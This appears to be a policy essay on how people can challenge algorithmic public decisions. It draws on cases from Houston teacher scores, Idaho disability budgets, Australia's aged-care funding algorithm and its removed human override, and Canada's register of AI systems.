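People who know that a tool was used to judge them may still be unable to check how it reached its result. Houston's school district rated teachers partly on scores that estimated how much they had improved their pupils' test results, and could end a teacher's contract over low scores. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017), a federal court allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The court did not find that the scores were inaccurate, and it rejected the argument that using them was irrational. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

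In Idaho, a formula set the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, using answers from an assessor's interview. Many budgets fell sharply, and the state's notices didn't explain why. At first, the state treated the formula as a trade secret. The lawsuit *K.W. v. Armstrong* forced the state to disclose it and revealed that its developers had discarded most of their original records because of errors and gaps. In 2016 a federal court held that the budget system violated participants' right to due process. The ACLU of New Jersey, a civil liberties group, calls the cuts arbitrary and says New Jersey still keeps secret the formula it uses to set similar budgets.

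Idaho's formula turned out to be faulty. The Houston court never had to decide whether the teachers' scores were wrong, because the secrecy of the calculation was enough to give them a case. That is a useful precedent for people who can't prove an error because they can't see the calculation. But both groups were suing public bodies under the US Constitution, and both had lawyers. A person bringing a claim alone would still need someone to test the formula, even after obtaining it.

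An assessment drafted by software has no formula to disclose. The elderly man would need the recording, the first draft and the signed version, so he could compare his words with the software's draft and see what the social worker changed. If the tool deletes audio after 30 days and the decision letter takes six weeks, the recording, which is the most useful evidence, will be gone before the letter arrives.

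### Correcting the record

Suppose the man still has the recording and asks the council to correct "Independent on stairs". The council may reply that this is the social worker's professional opinion and only add a note that he disagrees. UK data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate facts corrected, but it helps much less with opinions. He could argue that the sentence was never her opinion because the software wrote it, but she adopted it when she signed.

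Even a successful correction may change only the file. The care package stays the same unless someone reassesses his needs, and other teams may have copied the old wording. He should therefore ask for a new decision about his care as well as a correction to the record.

It can also be impossible to correct one person's result without risking changes to others. Houston's school district acknowledged that it would not promptly fix a teacher's mistaken score, because rerunning the analysis could change other teachers' scores. This made some administrative sense, since hundreds of settled ratings might have changed, but it meant that a teacher could lose her job over a mistake the district knew about.

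In Australia's aged care assessments, a correction may never reach the algorithm that sets the level of funding. Assessors can type notes about an older person into free-text boxes, but the algorithm doesn't use them, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The notes do help the assessor write a support plan. But if a daughter insists that the assessor record her mother's night-time wandering, and none of the scored questions cover it, the note won't change the funding.

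### Australia's aged-care algorithm

Australian aged care assessors may not override the algorithm's funding level for ongoing home support, even if they think it is clinically wrong. The rule took effect on 1 November 2025 with a new programme called Support at Home. An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, and another sets the person's priority on the waiting list. The levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

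According to an internal message in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), assessors can still use an override function, but only for short-term pathways, such as end-of-life care, and for residential care where they aren't also recommending ongoing home support. They should not use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4.

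The law nevertheless gives the final decision to a person, the assessment delegate. A senator asked what purpose the delegate served if she couldn't change the result. Julia Atkinson, a department official, answered that the delegate checks that staff have filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's decision is "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately represent the person being assessed. It is therefore fair to hold an assessor responsible for the accuracy of the answers, but not for the funding level.

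Officials told the Senate that the government had deliberately removed the override, in decisions made around the 2024–25 budget. They gave a serious reason, which was that people with similar needs got very different results under the old system. Assessors approved 20 to 25% of home care packages at the highest level nationally, but up to 60% in some places. However, Davy argues in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that consistent treatment can be unfair, particularly to people whose needs don't fit standard categories. She also warns of "agency laundering", in which officials distance themselves from a hard decision by attributing it to an algorithm. An older person who gets less support then struggles to find anyone who made that decision.

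The evidence behind the decision was thin on the most important question, whether the algorithm could replace the human decision-maker. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has cited a 2023 trial of over 22,000 assessments as a basis for the algorithm. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data in a report the department has released. It considered whether the data were fit for building a classification system to operate alongside funding assessments. It said its scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

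### What review exists in late 2026

An older person can ask the department to review a decision. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department received 989 requests after the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June it had finalised 606. It had upheld 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. The article does not give outcomes for the other 65 finalised requests.

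Of the 224 decisions that the department either upheld or changed, it changed 59%. That isn't the algorithm's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and see it through. The figure may not measure the algorithm's errors at all. If reviewers have to follow the rules that prescribe how to set the funding level, they can correct an answer and run the algorithm again, but they can't reject a result because it seems wrong. A review could then help someone whose answers were misrecorded, but not someone whose needs the algorithm undervalues despite correct answers.

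The government's changes in 2026 mostly left that limit in place. Liao describes a new escalation pathway for complex cases, in which assessors can change the inputs but must still accept the funding level the algorithm calculates. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, doubted that a referral procedure announced in July was enough.

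Anderson published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and he recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests (*Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, EconoTimes, 2026). He said the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created (*Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, Orange City Life). So the officials running the system may not have understood the transfer that the government had chosen.

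Anderson's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people received wrong results. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce results.

The department only noted his recommendation for a new law. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. A Senate committee has also called for a change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. An opposition bill would allow such intervention and require decision notices to explain how the tool was used.

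Restoring the override would also bring back some of the old inconsistency. As a compromise, delegates could override the level but would have to record a reason, and a panel would compare overrides across regions. If assessors in one state raised levels three times as often as those elsewhere, the panel could find out whether they were generous or the algorithm did not account for something about the people who live there.

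Like Allegheny's screeners, a reviewer who can change the result also needs evidence that the tool didn't supply. She should read the older person's account, speak to the family if she can, and write down her own choice of level before she sees the algorithm's. This takes longer than rerunning the software, but rerunning it would reproduce any fault in the original calculation.

### One fault in many cases

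Individual challenges are a poor way to find a fault that affects many people. Suppose a tool makes the same mistake in 200 of its 10,000 decisions. If 1% of the people affected ask for a review, the reviewer sees two cases and may fix both without realising that they have the same cause. The other 198 people keep the wrong result. An assumption of 1% isn't too pessimistic. Australian assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and at that pace, fewer than 1% of those assessed under the new rules would have asked for a review by June.

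A similar fault in another Australian system went undetected from April 2022 until September 2023. A change in the law in 2022 had given officials more discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payments. Nobody added this step to the software, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. It went on cancelling payments automatically, so in practice officials had no discretion. No appeal by a job seeker brought the error to light. External lawyers noticed it while advising on something else, and the responsible department then took almost ten months to decide to pause the cancellations.

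Idaho's participants did better because they sued as a group. Their lawyers could demand the data behind the formula and ask for a remedy that covered everyone, whereas one person's successful appeal would have changed only that person's budget. But the ruling against the formula came four years after the case began in 2012, which is longer than many people can wait for care.

An employer could find these faults much sooner if reviewers recorded why they changed each decision. When the reason involves the tool, someone should search for other cases with the same feature and reopen them, even if the people affected never complained. The Ombudsman found that the Australian department made too little use of complaints to detect problems in its aged-care system, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026).

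### What Canada's register records

A public register of AI systems could help with the first step of a challenge, which is learning that a tool exists. Canada's federal register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems in 42 government bodies. Das and colleagues analysed every entry. The entries give each system's name, developer, main users, status and capabilities, and many describe its data sources and the personal records it draws on. A person who suspects that software affected her case can look for it in the register, which the elderly man could not do.

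She may still not find it, because most of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies don't appear in the register. Das and colleagues couldn't find Chinook, a well-known tool used in processing visa applications, under that name. Its absence could be deliberate, or the register may describe it under another name, but either way an applicant searching for "Chinook" would find nothing.

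The register contains little information about what happens after the software produces its output. Das and colleagues found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret results or recognise failures, and many don't mention uncertainty. One border tool searches 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods, but its entry doesn't make clear whether an officer may ignore a flag or must act on it. A traveller needs to know this to decide whether to challenge the officer's judgement or the software's match.

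The fields and entries that Das and colleagues describe don't record how much a tool influences decisions. The register has a field for results, but many entries list goals there instead, such as a smaller backlog. Das and colleagues studied the register's text and did not observe staff using the systems, so they can't measure that influence either. They did not analyse the registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki, so another register may record it.

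An entry could report the tool's influence in a few lines, for example that staff override it in 6% of cases, that decisions differ in 15% of cases when the agency hides the output, and that reviewers changed 40 decisions last year because of a fault in the tool. The agency would have to collect these figures first, and some agencies don't even count how often staff disagree with the tool. When senators asked how often delegates had challenged the aged-care algorithm's result, Australian officials could not tell them.
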